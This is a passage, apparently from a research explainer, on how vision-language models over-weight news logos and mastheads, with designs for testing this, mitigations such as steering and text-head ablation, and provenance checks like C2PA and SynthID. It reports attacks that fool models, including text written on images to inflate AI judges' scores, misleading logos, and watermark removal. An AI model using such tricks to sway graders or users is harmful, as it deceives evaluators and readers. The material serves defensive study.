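Liao and Cao infer from the larger drop that the model represents low credibility more robustly than high credibility. This comparison is hard to interpret because they used one feature to lower one outlet's score and a different feature to raise another's. Adding and subtracting the same feature on the same pages would be a fairer test.

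There is better evidence that the low-credibility feature isn't specific to the eight outlets. When the researchers added it to pages from four reputable outlets, including NPR and Al Jazeera, that they hadn't used to select it, it had 61% of its original effect per unit. They also trained five autoencoders from different random starting points, and each contained features strongly correlated with the credibility score, though not always the same ones.

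Liao and Cao used the autoencoder to look for individual features that make the outlet outweigh the sourcing, but the results were inconclusive because information about credibility was spread across many features. Their explanation of the override therefore depends on the patching experiment.

### The model can judge the sourcing

The model doesn't rely on the outlet because it misreads the article. When Liao and Cao asked whether the same pages cited specific sources, its answers followed the sourcing, as the average log-odds of "Yes" show:

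| | Well sourced | Poorly sourced |
|---|---|---|
| Reputable outlets | +2.17 (90%) | −7.27 (under 0.1%) |
| Tabloids | +2.40 (92%) | −6.99 (under 0.1%) |

The gap between well-sourced and poorly sourced articles was more than nine units, almost three times the gap on the credibility question. The model scored the tabloids slightly higher than the reputable outlets. It therefore had the information it needed to doubt the poorly sourced pages it called credible when they carried a reputable outlet's name.

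Liao and Cao call this deference to the outlet. The other explanation is that the model took the credibility question to be about the newspaper. The patching and steering experiments can't rule this out because they all used that question. Repeating the patching with a question about the article's claims would show whether the outlet's signal still dominates.

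## How can you test whether a model gives a cue too much weight?

You can test whether a model gives a logo too much weight by showing it the same page with and without the logo, then comparing how much its answer changes with how much it should have changed. Liao and Cao, Dessai and others have measured such changes, but mostly without working out how large they should be.

### Why zero effect is the wrong target

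A model that ignored sources completely would get a perfect score on a test that counts only changed answers, even though it would treat a confirmed Reuters report like an anonymous rumor.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found that Claude Opus 5 resisted bad suggestions partly by resisting suggestions in general. Their test used text and gave models factual questions together with a suggested answer. For half of the questions the suggestion was wrong, and for the other half it corrected a mistake the model had made. When the suggestion came from the user, Opus 5 adopted it 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time, which makes Opus 5 look much more robust. But when it came from a supposedly trustworthy source, such as an expert or a textbook, Opus 5 still adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5.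 Instructions to defer less to the user also made models follow good sources less.

A model should give little weight to a logo that anyone could have copied and much more to a confirmed source, so a test has to measure both weights.

### Setting up the test

1. Choose the judgement. Ask separately about the page's authenticity, the outlet's reliability and the truth of the story.
2. Fix the content. Use the same article, image size and prompt in every version.
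3. Swap one cue. In a counterfactual swap, two images differ in one cue only, so any consistent change in the answer is due to that cue.
4. Add a page with no masthead and one with an invented masthead as controls, as Liao and Cao did.
5. Vary the quality of the evidence separately, and combine each version of the article with each cue.
6. Repeat each trial in a new chat.
7. Compute the uncertainty by article, because images of the same article are not independent.

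Each chat should contain only one image, because showing the original and the altered copy together tests whether a model can compare them, which is a different skill from judging a single screenshot. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), models that saw both versions together usually became more accurate, but some changed little or relied even more on what they expected to see.

Repeating trials helps because a model's answers vary by chance. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), this variation is usually larger than the variation from the choice of questions. On a set of 164 programming problems, averaging repeated answers cut the standard error of a comparison between two models from about 4 percentage points to 1 or 2. If a tester reads the logits directly, repeating an identical image adds almost nothing, and varying the wording of the question is more useful.

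The test itself also needs checking. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes three checks. In a null test, the tester compares two sets of answers collected under identical conditions, and the comparison should show no effect. In a positive control, the tester makes a change that should certainly have an effect, such as telling the model that the newspaper has denied publishing the page. The tester also decides in advance how small an effect must be to count as none.

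### How many articles are enough?

The number of different articles can matter more than the number of images. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) showed this with school math problems, many of which were variants of the same template. The score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, but 9.2 points when they all came from ten templates.

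The usual approximation is that grouping multiplies the variance of an average by:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of items per group, and ρ measures how similar items in the same group are, from 0 for unrelated items to 1 for identical ones. Liao and Cao's 96 pages came from six articles, so m is 16. If ρ were 0.3, a value chosen for illustration, the variance would be 5.5 times as large, and the 96 pages would provide about as much information as 17 unrelated ones.

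A counterfactual swap reduces this problem, because subtracting one version's score from the other's removes anything that affects the article's credibility in both versions. The remaining uncertainty comes from how much the logo's effect varies between articles, and six articles give only a rough estimate of that variation.

Dessai calculated uncertainty by resampling whole questions with all their repetitions. This works with 45 questions but can fail with very few groups. For Qiu's ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time, and resampling whole templates raised this to 85%. Estimating ρ from separate pilot data and widening the intervals accordingly brought the figure close to 95%.

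Formulas based on the normal distribution are unreliable for tests with fewer than a few hundred items, as *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues. A report of "no effect" should state the smallest effect the test could have detected. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends this for comparisons between models.

### Errors that can spoil the result

The most serious error is to ask the model about the source and then draw conclusions about the claim. The wording should make clear which one the question is about, as in "Did The New York Times publish this page?" or "Is the main claim of this article true?"

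Brand and layout are easy to confuse. Liao and Cao gave each outlet only one layout. A better design would show every outlet in every layout. Their separate test of layout compared a broadsheet page with a social media page that had a platform bar, a verification badge and engagement counts, so it can't show which of these made a difference.

A pasted logo can change an answer by covering part of the picture. Qraitem and colleagues used a plain-patch check to rule this out. They found that marks worked best along the top edge, especially in the middle, so a logo should stay in the same position in every version.

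Artificial pages make it easy to control what changes, but they may not represent real pages. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) warns that generated images can contain artifacts, and describes editing only the faces in real photographs. A news test could likewise replace only the logo in real screenshots. On Liao and Cao's unedited screenshots of live sites, the outlets' scores spanned 9.25 log-odds, not far below the 10.91 for their artificial pages.

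A model that grades the answers may have the same weakness as the model under test. In *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) had vision-language models score how well generated images matched their instructions. Writing the instruction on the image raised GPT-4.1's average scores by 4% to 7%, depending on the subject, and LLaVA-1.5's by 39% to 110%. Adding the label "Reference Image" had mixed effects on GPT-4.1's scores but raised LLaVA-1.5's by 7% to 37%. Telling another judge, GPT-4.1-mini, to disregard superficial changes barely helped.

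*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) reports that vision-language models used as judges can ignore the image and favor whichever answer is more informative. A test with fixed answer options doesn't need a judge. If the answers are free text, the judge should see only the text and not know which cue the model saw, and a person should check a sample of its judgments.

Ratios such as the Source-Override Index can mislead when the denominator is small or changes. If a logo moves the score by 0.3 and good evidence moves it by 0.1, the index is 3, although neither matters much. When Liao and Cao told their model to weigh only the evidence, the index fell by 97%, from 1.79 to 0.05, while the gap between reputable outlets and tabloids fell by 89%. The index fell further because the effect of good sourcing more than doubled. Reporting both effects alongside the ratio lets readers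 see the size of each.

### How much should a logo count?

Suppose that a newspaper's logo appears on 95% of genuine items and 60% of fakes. These numbers are invented. By Bayes' rule, seeing the logo should raise the log-odds that an item is genuine by:

ln(0.95 / 0.60) = 0.46

If a logo warrants a shift of 0.46 log-odds, it should raise the probability from 50% to 61%. A model whose log-odds rise by 2 goes from 50% to 88%, so it gives the logo more than four times the warranted weight. The excess is 1.54 log-odds. This excess is worth reporting alongside the ratio, because the ratio becomes very large when the warranted shift is close to zero.

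How much the logo should shift a model's log-odds depends on the comparison image. The figure of 0.46 applies if the other image hides whether there is a logo, for example because the top of the page is cropped off. If the other image visibly lacks the logo, that absence is evidence of a fake. Only 5% of genuine items lack the logo, compared with 40% of fakes, so its absence should lower the log-odds by 2.08. The log-odds should therefore be 0.46 + 2.08, or 2.54, higher for a page with the logo than for a page visibly without it. A model that shifts by only 2 between those two pages gives the logo slightly too little weight.

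In real cases, we may not know how many fakes carry a logo. A tester can state the rates in the prompt or ask the model for its own estimates. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) took the second approach in *BASIL*, using text questions such as how a conversation would end. They asked the model how likely an outcome was, and how likely a piece of evidence would be if the outcome did or didn't happen. From these answers they calculated what the model should believe after seeing the evidence, and compared that with what it reported.

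This method can distinguish two causes of the same mistake. If a model estimates that 95% of genuine items and 13% of fakes carry the logo, a shift of 2 follows from its estimates, and the model's mistake is underestimating how often forgers copy logos. If it estimates 95% and 60% but still shifts by 2, it has failed to apply its own estimates.

### Why raw logits need calibration

The warranted shift of 0.46 is a change in the log-odds that an item is genuine. The difference between a model's "Yes" and "No" logits is the log-odds that it answers "Yes" rather than "No", which may be on a different scale. In *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2025) illustrate this with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The best prediction for every toss is heads, so a model trained to predict correctly may put almost all its probability on "heads". They recommend asking the model to state a probability,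 though stated probabilities can be inaccurate too.

Calibration adjusts a model's probabilities to match how often it is right. The tester collects items known to be genuine or fake, records the model's log-odds for each, and fits a correction so that about 80% of the items given a probability of 80% really are genuine. A common correction, Platt scaling, appears in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026). In log-odds it is:

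calibrated log-odds = a × raw log-odds + b

Subtracting one score from another cancels the constant b, so only a affects the size of a shift. Temperature scaling is a simpler method that leaves out b and divides the raw log-odds by a number called the temperature.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, found a best temperature of 3.3 for Gemma 3 12B on questions about the latitudes of cities. If the same value applied to the logo example, a raw shift of 2 would become a calibrated shift of 0.61, close enough to the warranted 0.46 that most of the apparent overweighting would disappear.

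But you can't simply reuse a temperature from one model and task for another. In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026), one model's "Yes" and "No" logits were overconfident and another's were much less so. Calibration can also fail when the input's style changes, as *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) found for models that detect fake news.

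For a logo test, the tester should fit the correction on pages with the logo hidden, then apply the same correction to pages with the logo visible. Fitting a separate correction for pages with the logo could remove the error the test is meant to find.

After calibrating their model, Kumaran and colleagues compared how it changed its answers with how an ideal Bayesian observer would. The model gave far more weight to advice against its first answer than to advice supporting it. Xie and Alanwar planned a similar comparison for their recolored objects, but their Bayesian prediction failed a calibration check, so they reported only how much the object's name changed the answers. A tester who can't calibrate a model can likewise report how much a logo changed its answer, but not whether that change was too large.

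### Varying the brand and the origin together

A fuller test would vary both the displayed brand and the information the model receives about the page's origin. The following design is an illustration with invented numbers.

Each article appears under a trusted newspaper's masthead, under a tabloid's and with the masthead hidden. The prompt gives one of three kinds of information about the origin:

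- confirmed: a search tool found the article on the newspaper's own website;
- unknown: nobody has checked;
- contradicted: the newspaper has denied publishing it.

An invented masthead of unknown origin serves as an extra control. The model answers separately whether the named newspaper published the page and whether the main claim is true.

For the question about publication, the main comparison is between a visible and a hidden masthead when the origin is unknown. Given the logo rates above, the difference should be 0.46. A second comparison is between confirmed and contradicted origin under the same masthead, where the difference should be large.

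For the question about the claim, the tester compares the trusted newspaper with the tabloid at each level of origin. Suppose that 98% of the newspaper's stories, 70% of the tabloid's and 10% of forgeries are true, that half of the unchecked items are genuine, and that the logo rates above apply to both outlets. The table shows the warranted gap in log-odds and the gaps for two imaginary models:

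| | Confirmed | Unknown | Contradicted | Confirmed minus contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warranted gap | 3.0 | 0.7 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Model that trusts every logo | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Model that ignores outlets | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows whether a model uses reputation only when it has evidence that the outlet published the story. Both imaginary models score zero there, although the second would get full marks on a test that only penalized reliance on logos.

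The information about origin must come from somewhere the forger can't write. Shapira and colleagues found that most models followed a user's report of what a lookup tool had returned nearly as often as they followed the tool's own output. The test would therefore benefit from a version in which the words "confirmed by the publisher" appear only inside the image, where the model should give them very little weight.

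## What makes a model rely less on these cues?

A one-sentence instruction almost removed the effect of an outlet's name in one small model, but similar instructions did little in other tests. Developers can also hide a cue from the model, suppress its effect inside the network, or train the model to give it less weight. Most of these methods weaken a cue whether or not it is reliable, so a model can lose useful knowledge about sources or some of its ability to read text.

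### Telling a model to judge by the evidence

When Liao and Cao told their main model to weigh only the evidence and ignore the outlet, the gap between reputable outlets and tabloids on poorly sourced pages fell by 89%, from 5.79 log-odds to 0.65. Under a reputable name, the average score of these pages fell from +1.58 to −6.67, so the probability of a "Yes" dropped from 83% to about 0.1%.

The instruction may have led the model to report on the citations instead of rating the outlet. Under a reputable name, good sourcing raised the score by 8.02 with the instruction, compared with 3.29 without it. The resulting scores, about +1.4 with good sourcing and −6.6 without it, are close to the +2.17 and −7.27 the model gave when asked whether the article cited specific sources.

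That helps if the user wants to know how well an article supports its claims, but it doesn't help much against forgeries. The well-sourced articles differed from the others only in presentation, and a forger can invent a named official as easily as copy a logo. The better presentation multiplied the odds of a "Yes" by about 27 without the instruction and by about 3,000 with it.

### Why similar instructions failed in other tests

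Dessai's models switched answers about 20 percentage points more often with the official answer key, even though they were told to ignore it. In the news test by Khan and colleagues, telling models not to favor any source did little, and sometimes moved their choices further toward left-leaning and centrist articles.

One possible reason is that a prohibition doesn't specify what the model should use instead. Khan and colleagues had more success with prompts that named a goal. When GPT-4.1-Nano had to choose between Amazon sellers, it picked the cheapest 48.4% of the time without guidance and 70% of the time when told to prioritize price. When told to prioritize fast delivery, it chose the fastest seller 69.3% of the time, up from 53.9%. The researchers see no conflict between the two results because the shopping prompts steered the model toward a factor, while the news prompt asked it to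 disregard an existing preference.

Liao and Cao's prompt told the model to weigh the evidence and not to consider the outlet. Testing each instruction separately on the same pages would show which one mattered.

A named goal isn't always enough, though. Dessai's models also had one, to solve the question, but both answers to each question were defensible, so a model that tried to ignore the answer key had little else to go on. The three articles in each of Khan and colleagues' news choices covered the same event and may also have differed little in quality, which would leave the outlet's name as an easy way to decide. Liao and Cao's articles, by contrast, differed sharply in sourcing.

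The experiments also measured different things. Dessai included the instruction in every trial, so the instruction may have prevented a much larger effect. Khan and colleagues' models had to choose one article, so even a weak remaining preference could determine which one they chose. The 89% reduction comes from a single model with 7 billion parameters. Anyone relying on such a prompt should test it on the model and task they plan to use.

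### Hiding a mark

Removing a source's name prevents a model from favoring that name. When Khan and colleagues repeated their news test without the outlets' names, the models' choices differed substantially from those made with the names visible. A name is easy to delete from text when it has its own field, but in a screenshot, software first has to find the name or logo.

SLANT, the toolkit for finding misleading logos, includes two methods for images. One, which Qraitem and colleagues call masking, covers logos with a black box. It finds them using OWLv2, a detector that searches an image for things described in words.

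The other method, cropping, needs no detector. It cuts five pieces from the image, one at each corner and one in the center, and adds a mirror image of each. The model scores all ten crops, and the result is the average:

score = (M(c₁) + M(c₂) + … + M(c₁₀)) / 10

Here M(c) is the model's score for one crop. Suppose a small logo in one corner adds 3 to the score of any crop that contains it. If only that corner's crop and its mirror image contain the logo, it adds 0.6 to the average. But four such logos, one in each corner, would add 2.4, almost as much as a single logo adds without cropping.

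Neither masking nor cropping worked better on every task. Masking restored more of the hateful-meme detectors' accuracy. Cropping made them miss more hateful memes even when nobody had added a logo, probably because it cut off some of the words or symbols that made the memes hateful. Cropping was generally better for recognizing objects. When the models had to choose between words such as "greedy" and "generous" for a person's face, the two methods worked about equally well for CLIP, but cropping worked better for LLaVA. In some tests, the models still performed much worse than they did without logos.

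Cropping also means running the model ten times per image, and masking depends on the detector finding every logo. Qraitem and colleagues didn't test news pages, which seem a poor fit for both methods. A crop can separate a claim from the words that attribute it to someone. Masking the masthead can leave the outlet's name visible in the web address or the text, and it hides genuine mastheads as well as forged ones.

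### Describing a mark

Another approach is to mention the added text or logo in the prompt. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with possible captions. If someone writes "cat" on a picture of a dog, the word makes the picture more similar to "a photo of a cat". Earlier researchers changed the dog caption to say that the photo shows a dog with "cat" written on it. This caption matches both the animal and the writing, so the word no longer favors only the wrong answer.

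In *Web Artifact Attacks*, Qraitem and colleagues extended this method to logos and other graphics, which have no exact wording to copy into a caption. For CLIP, they proposed using software to find text and graphics in the image and add descriptions of them to the captions. LLaVA can write its own descriptions, so they asked it to describe any such marks.

The descriptions reduced attack success rates by up to 15%, so most of the successful attacks still worked. Text attacks remained the most effective, and the descriptions weakened graphics without text the least. The method might also be less suitable for authority cues, because a description such as "a page with the Reuters logo" identifies the logo but doesn't indicate how much to trust it.

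### Steering the credibility score

Researchers with access to a model's internal values can weaken a cue without changing the image or the prompt. Liao and Cao did this by adding their low-credibility feature at layer 20, but only for pages from reputable outlets. On poorly sourced pages, this reduced the gap between reputable outlets and tabloids by 41%, from 5.79 to 3.44. It also kept 75% of the effect of good sourcing.

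The table compares steering with the instruction to judge by the evidence, for pages from reputable outlets. The values marked "about" follow from the reported effects of sourcing:

| | No intervention | Steering | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well sourced | +4.87 (99%) | about +1.7 (85%) | about +1.4 (79%) |
| Poorly sourced | +1.58 (83%) | −0.76 (32%) | −6.67 (0.1%) |
| Effect of good sourcing | 3.29 | about 2.5 | 8.02 |

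Steering changed the model's average answer on the poorly sourced pages from "Yes" to "No". But it lowered the scores of the well-sourced pages more, by about 3.2, compared with 2.3 for the poorly sourced ones. In effect, it made the model trust reputable outlets less in general, without making its answers depend more on the evidence.

Liao and Cao didn't steer the tabloids' pages, so the tabloids' scores were bound to stay the same. They describe the method as selective because those scores didn't change. To apply the method only to pages that carry a reputable name, a system would first have to identify those pages.

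A larger dose reduced the gap to 0.23, which was no longer statistically significant. For outlets that weren't used to select the feature, none of the doses tested closed the gap. That gap started larger, at 9.33, partly because the model rated InfoWars and Breitbart even lower than the original tabloids.

Unlike a prompt, steering has an adjustable strength and doesn't depend on the model following an instruction. But it requires access to the model's internal activations, which users of most commercial models don't have.

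### Switching off the heads that read text

Steering acts on the model's judgement of an outlet, while other methods act earlier by making CLIP less sensitive to writing in the image. Hufe and colleagues' method, Dyslexify, tries switching off the attention heads that attend most to text, and keeps each one off only if doing so helps CLIP recognize objects with misleading labels. It stops when accuracy on ordinary photographs would fall by a percentage point or more, or when ten heads in a row have failed to help.

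Defense-Prefix, which Azuma and Matsui introduced in 2023, adds a learned token to the captions that CLIP compares with the picture and leaves the image encoder unchanged. Training the token requires labeled images, whereas Dyslexify uses them only to check accuracy.

Liu and colleagues compared both with their own method, which switches off heads with low Clarity Scores, a sign that they respond to writing. They also tested an adaptive version, which switches off a head only when its output is unusually strong compared with its usual output on pictures without text. The table shows the percentage of objects recognized correctly, averaged over five CLIP models. Every test set except the first contains misleading text:

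| Method | Ordinary photos | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | ImageNet-100-Text-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 | 57.7 |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4 | 63.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 | 70.1 |
| Dyslexify | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.7 | 70.9 | 71.4 |
| Low Clarity Scores | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 | 75.3 |
| Low Clarity Scores, adaptive | 81.4 | 67.7 | 76.8 | 68.4 | 74.8 |

All the methods helped considerably and only slightly reduced performance on ordinary photographs. Switching off heads with low Clarity Scores gave the best or joint best result on every set with misleading text. The adaptive version improved these results less but almost eliminated the loss on ordinary photographs, reducing it from 3.3 points to 0.4 in the largest encoder.

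Small differences between methods mean little on some of these sets. PAINT has only 110 photographs, so the margin of error for one encoder is about nine points. The ranking of methods can also depend on the encoder. In Hufe and colleagues' own comparison, which used one model, Defense-Prefix scored 82.8% on Disentangling against Dyslexify's 60.6%, while Dyslexify scored higher on RTA-100 and PAINT.

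Joseph and colleagues suppressed sparse-autoencoder features in CLIP instead of whole heads. Liu and colleagues describe the results as comparable to those of Defense-Prefix, but say the lack of available code prevented a direct comparison.

Hufe and colleagues tested a much simpler method than Dyslexify, using text-detection software to find the writing in each image and then blurring it. On photographs with printed false labels, blurring gave higher accuracy than Dyslexify for all five encoders. For the second-largest encoder, accuracy was 79.6% with blurring, 68.8% with Dyslexify and 46.7% with neither. Blurring hardly changed accuracy on ordinary photographs, but the text detector has to run on every image, while Dyslexify changes the model once and adds no computation afterward.

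### The cost of removing text

Recognizing the objects in ordinary photographs rarely requires reading, so the small losses there understate the damage to a model's ability to read. When Hufe and colleagues asked CLIP to identify the word in a picture from a short list, Dyslexify reduced accuracy from about 66% to 36% in one mid-sized encoder, and from 75% to 54% in the largest. Liu and colleagues expect their method to weaken text reading too, but didn't measure by how much.

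Losing the ability to read can be acceptable when text shouldn't affect the answer. Hufe and colleagues tested a CLIP-based model that classifies skin lesions, a task that doesn't require reading words in the photograph. On one dataset, misleading labels lowered the model's accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and Dyslexify raised it to 81.4%.

A news screenshot is mostly words, so blurring them would remove the article along with the masthead. Switching off CLIP's text heads would have a similar effect, because they respond to writing in general. These methods also act on the image encoder, but the influence of an outlet's reputation appears much later, inside the language model. Switching off text heads barely helped full vision-language models even against misleading labels.

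### Can training change the weight of a source?

Training can change which sources a model prefers. Khan and colleagues compared two models built from the same base, Llama-3.1-8B. Meta had trained one to follow instructions, and DeepSeek had trained the other on examples from its reasoning model R1. The two models' source preferences differed markedly, though the comparison doesn't show which training examples were responsible.

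Filtering the original training data may be less effective. Khan and colleagues counted the documents in ten text collections that mention an outlet together with "journalistic standards", but the counts didn't explain the models' rankings. Fox News had a high count but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC had low counts but ranked high. Reducing such mentions might therefore have little effect.

Qraitem and colleagues tested CLIP models trained on DataComp, a dataset filtered for quality, and found them only slightly less vulnerable to misleading text and logos. They suggest that the filter favored images that matched their captions well but didn't specifically remove text and logos. They recommend captions that better explain the role of logos and graphics in a picture.

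Fine-tuning can target a particular mistake more directly. Deng and colleagues reduced models' bias toward text by fine-tuning them on questions with added text. But their training addressed how models weigh words against pictures, which is a different problem from giving a logo the right weight.

Training can also fit a model too closely to its examples. Hufe and colleagues trained Defense-Prefix on a version of ImageNet-100 with misleading text. Accuracy rose by 1.9 points on the ordinary ImageNet-100 but fell by 3.4 points on pictures of aircraft. Hufe and colleagues suspect that Defense-Prefix also learned features specific to ImageNet-100. A model trained on a few newspapers' logos could likewise learn how to treat those logos but not others.

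### Training on swapped cues

Training examples for logos could come in pairs that show the same page with different mastheads. A consistency objective then penalizes the model if its answers differ by more or less than they should. A simple version of the loss, the quantity that training tries to minimize, is:

L = −log P(correct | x) + λ × (s(x) − s(x′) − d)²

Here x is the original page, x′ is the copy with a swapped masthead, and s is the model's calibrated log-odds of "Yes". d is how much s should differ between the two pages given their mastheads, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

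The first term rewards the right answer on the original page. Without it, a model could often keep the penalty low by giving every page nearly the same score. The second term corrects the effect of the masthead. For example, when the question is whether an article cites named sources, the masthead doesn't matter, so d is 0. If the original page scores +4 and the copy −1, the penalty is 25λ, and training pushes the two scores together.

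When the question is whether the article's main claim is true, d depends on what the model knows about the page's origin. In the earlier example, where 98% of the newspaper's stories and 70% of the tabloid's are true, d is 3.0 if the prompt confirms the origin, 0.7 if nobody has checked it, and 0 if the outlet has denied publishing the story.

The original pages should keep the real connection between outlets and accuracy. If the training data showed every article equally often under every masthead, and the first term applied to all the copies, the mastheads would carry no information about whether a claim was true. The model would then do best by ignoring them, even without a consistency penalty, although mastheads in actual news do carry that information.

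### Losing warranted knowledge about sources

Setting d to 0 for every question would have the same result. If the newspaper and the tabloid were equally common, a model that ignored the outlet would give each story an 84% chance of being true. That is too low for the newspaper's stories and much too high for the tabloid's, even when there is no doubt about who published them.

A model's use of these cues can reflect quite specific knowledge. Khan and colleagues gave models research papers that were identical except for the journal's name. The models chose the paper attributed to the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for medicine, but only 19% of the time for computer vision. Training a model to ignore journals' names would remove this distinction between fields along with any undue deference to famous journals.

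Liao and Cao's two remedies, steering and an instruction to ignore the outlet, cannot correct a particular error such as the model's favorable rating of the Daily Mail. Steering changes the general credibility score rather than the rating of one outlet, and the instruction suppresses accurate ratings along with inaccurate ones.

Better ratings still wouldn't help a model determine whether an outlet published a particular page. That requires evidence of origin that a forger can't copy along with the logo.

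## Can a system check an image's origin instead of trusting its look?

A system can check the origin a logo implies against evidence other than the image's appearance. A web address can show whether a page belongs to the brand it displays, a signed record can show who issued a file, and an invisible watermark can show that an AI tool made an image. Each check works for only some images, and a screenshot often loses both the address and the signed record.

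### Comparing the brand with the web address

A forger can copy a bank's logo but can't normally put a page on the bank's own domain. Phishing detectors use this difference. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025), a survey, gives the rule: if a page presents itself as a brand but isn't on one of that brand's legitimate domains, it is a phishing page. A program can apply the rule in four steps:

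1. Identify the brand that the page displays.
2. Look up the brand's official domains.
3. Get the page's actual address from the browser.
4. Compare them, and flag the page if they don't match.

The fake Fox News article at foxnews.cx would fail this check, because the real site is at foxnews.com. The program must compare the registered domain, not just search the address for a familiar name, because an address beginning with foxnews.com.example.net belongs to whoever controls example.net.

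Phishpedia, a well-known phishing detector, first looks for a logo in a screenshot and matches it against a stored collection, which is often the hardest step. *PhishGen* (2026) tested it on phishing pages written by language models and found that it flagged only 15.5% of the working ones. The pages reproduced the brand's name 84.4% of the time but its logo only 18.2%. When GPT-4.1 imitated Facebook, 84.6% of its pages had the logo and Phishpedia caught 87.5%. No model reproduced the Wells Fargo logo, and Phishpedia caught almost none of the pages imitating that bank. It may do better against ordinary criminals, who can copy the real logo file.

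A detector can avoid this weakness by also reading the page. The survey describes KnowPhish, which collects brands' logos, alternative names and domains, and uses a language model to identify the brand from the page's code and address.

Vision-language models can also name the brand, but each kind of input can mislead them. *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?* (2025) compared screenshots, logos, addresses and HTML code. When GPT failed to identify a logo, 84.6% of its answers mentioned color or style. Addresses and code often contained irrelevant words that led models to the wrong brand. Deng and colleagues added invented brand names to pages' code, and they point out that a model that accepted one would have no official address to compare with the page's own. A system should treat such a page as unverified rather than safe.

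A mismatch between a page's logo and its address doesn't always mean fraud, since a shop may display the logos of the payment companies it accepts. The check also needs the real address, so if a user uploads only a screenshot, the system has to find the page or use another method.

### What a signed record proves

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes an open standard for attaching signed records, called Content Credentials, to images, videos and other files. A record contains statements about the file, called assertions, such as when a camera took the picture, what edits followed and whether an AI tool was involved.

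The record also contains a hash, a short code that software computes from the file's content. Changing even one pixel changes the hash. According to C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, the camera or software combines the assertions into a claim and signs it with the signer's credential. Creating the signature requires a private key, but anyone can check it with the matching public key.

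Suppose a newspaper signs a photograph and a forger alters it. A checking program recomputes the photograph's hash, which no longer matches the one in the signed record. If the forger also replaces the hash in the record, the signature check fails, because the forger doesn't have the newspaper's private key.

A valid signature shows that the file and its record haven't changed since signing. A program can also check whether the signer is on a list of trusted signers. But the signer may be a camera or an editing program, and identifying people or organizations requires an extension to the core standard. A valid credential therefore proves that a particular newspaper issued an image only if the credential links the signature to that newspaper.

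A screenshot is a new file, so it doesn't contain the original's provenance record. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) notes that uploads, resizing and format changes can also break or remove this metadata. C2PA addresses this by linking the record to an invisible watermark or a fingerprint of the picture, which software can use to find the record online. The screenshot still won't match the original's hash, so someone has to compare the two images. Otherwise, a forger could keep a real photograph and change the headline above it without being detected.

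Even an intact camera signature doesn't show that the scene was real. A forger could display a fake front page on a screen and photograph it. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers raised this objection to an iPhone 18 Pro mode that signs image data at the sensor. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* addresses it by checking that the subject was three-dimensional, but as of December 2026 the service supports only still images. A signature is also only as reliable as the device that makes it. *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) presents an AI-generated image that passes verification as an unedited camera photo.

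### Invisible watermarks

An invisible watermark is part of the pixels, so it can survive a screenshot that removes the metadata. Google's SynthID adds this kind of watermark, and a detector looks for it. By May 2026 Google had marked more than 100 billion images and videos, according to PPC Land. OpenAI began adding SynthID to its images that month and to supported audio in July.

Gemini was the main AI assistant that could check for these marks in 2026. OpenAI offers its check on a separate web page and to developers through an interface. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* and OpenAI describe these tools:

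| Tool | Files | Whose content it can identify |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, Google Search and Chrome | Images, video, audio | Google |
| SynthID Detector | Images, video, audio | Google and partners, including OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao |
| OpenAI's verification page | Images, audio | OpenAI |

Simons (2026) reports in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* that the SynthID Detector opened to everyone on October 7. Support for Apple's marks was due to follow. The European Broadcasting Union adds that Gemini can also verify C2PA credentials. Google limits video uploads to Gemini to 90 seconds and 100 MB.

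Gemini combines the watermark check with its own reasoning, according to Google's *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*. A detected watermark is strong evidence that an AI tool created or edited the file, while the model's opinion that the lighting looks natural is much weaker evidence that no AI tool was used.

A missing watermark is also weak evidence of an image's origin. Suppose half of a set of images are AI-generated, and the detector finds a mark on 30% of those and on none of the others. Finding no mark then lowers the probability that an image is AI-generated only from 50% to 41%. OpenAI's tool therefore reports no firm conclusion when it finds no signal.

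Attackers may also remove or forge invisible marks. *RobustSora* (Wang, Liu and Sun, 2025) describes an earlier test of several video watermarking methods in which attackers who fully understood a method could do both every time. The test doesn't show how SynthID would fare against an attacker without that knowledge, but EBU reports that people have made tools they say can remove it.

A watermark can indicate whether AI was used to make a news screenshot, but not whether the newspaper whose logo appears in it published the page. A forger can change the text of a real web page without using AI, and a newspaper can publish an AI-generated illustration.

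### Visible AI watermarks as a test case

Visible AI watermarks are weak evidence for a model to rely on because anyone can edit them. OpenAI's video generator Sora, which AARP's *AI Slop Is Dangerous. Here’s How to Detect It* says is being discontinued, put a small logo and the word "Sora" on its videos. Free tools for removing the mark soon appeared.

Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), in *AI Fools Itself*, a NewsGuard report, used one of these tools on 20 Sora videos that promoted false claims. They showed three chatbots both versions and asked of each video "is this real" and "is this AI-generated". These were the failure rates:

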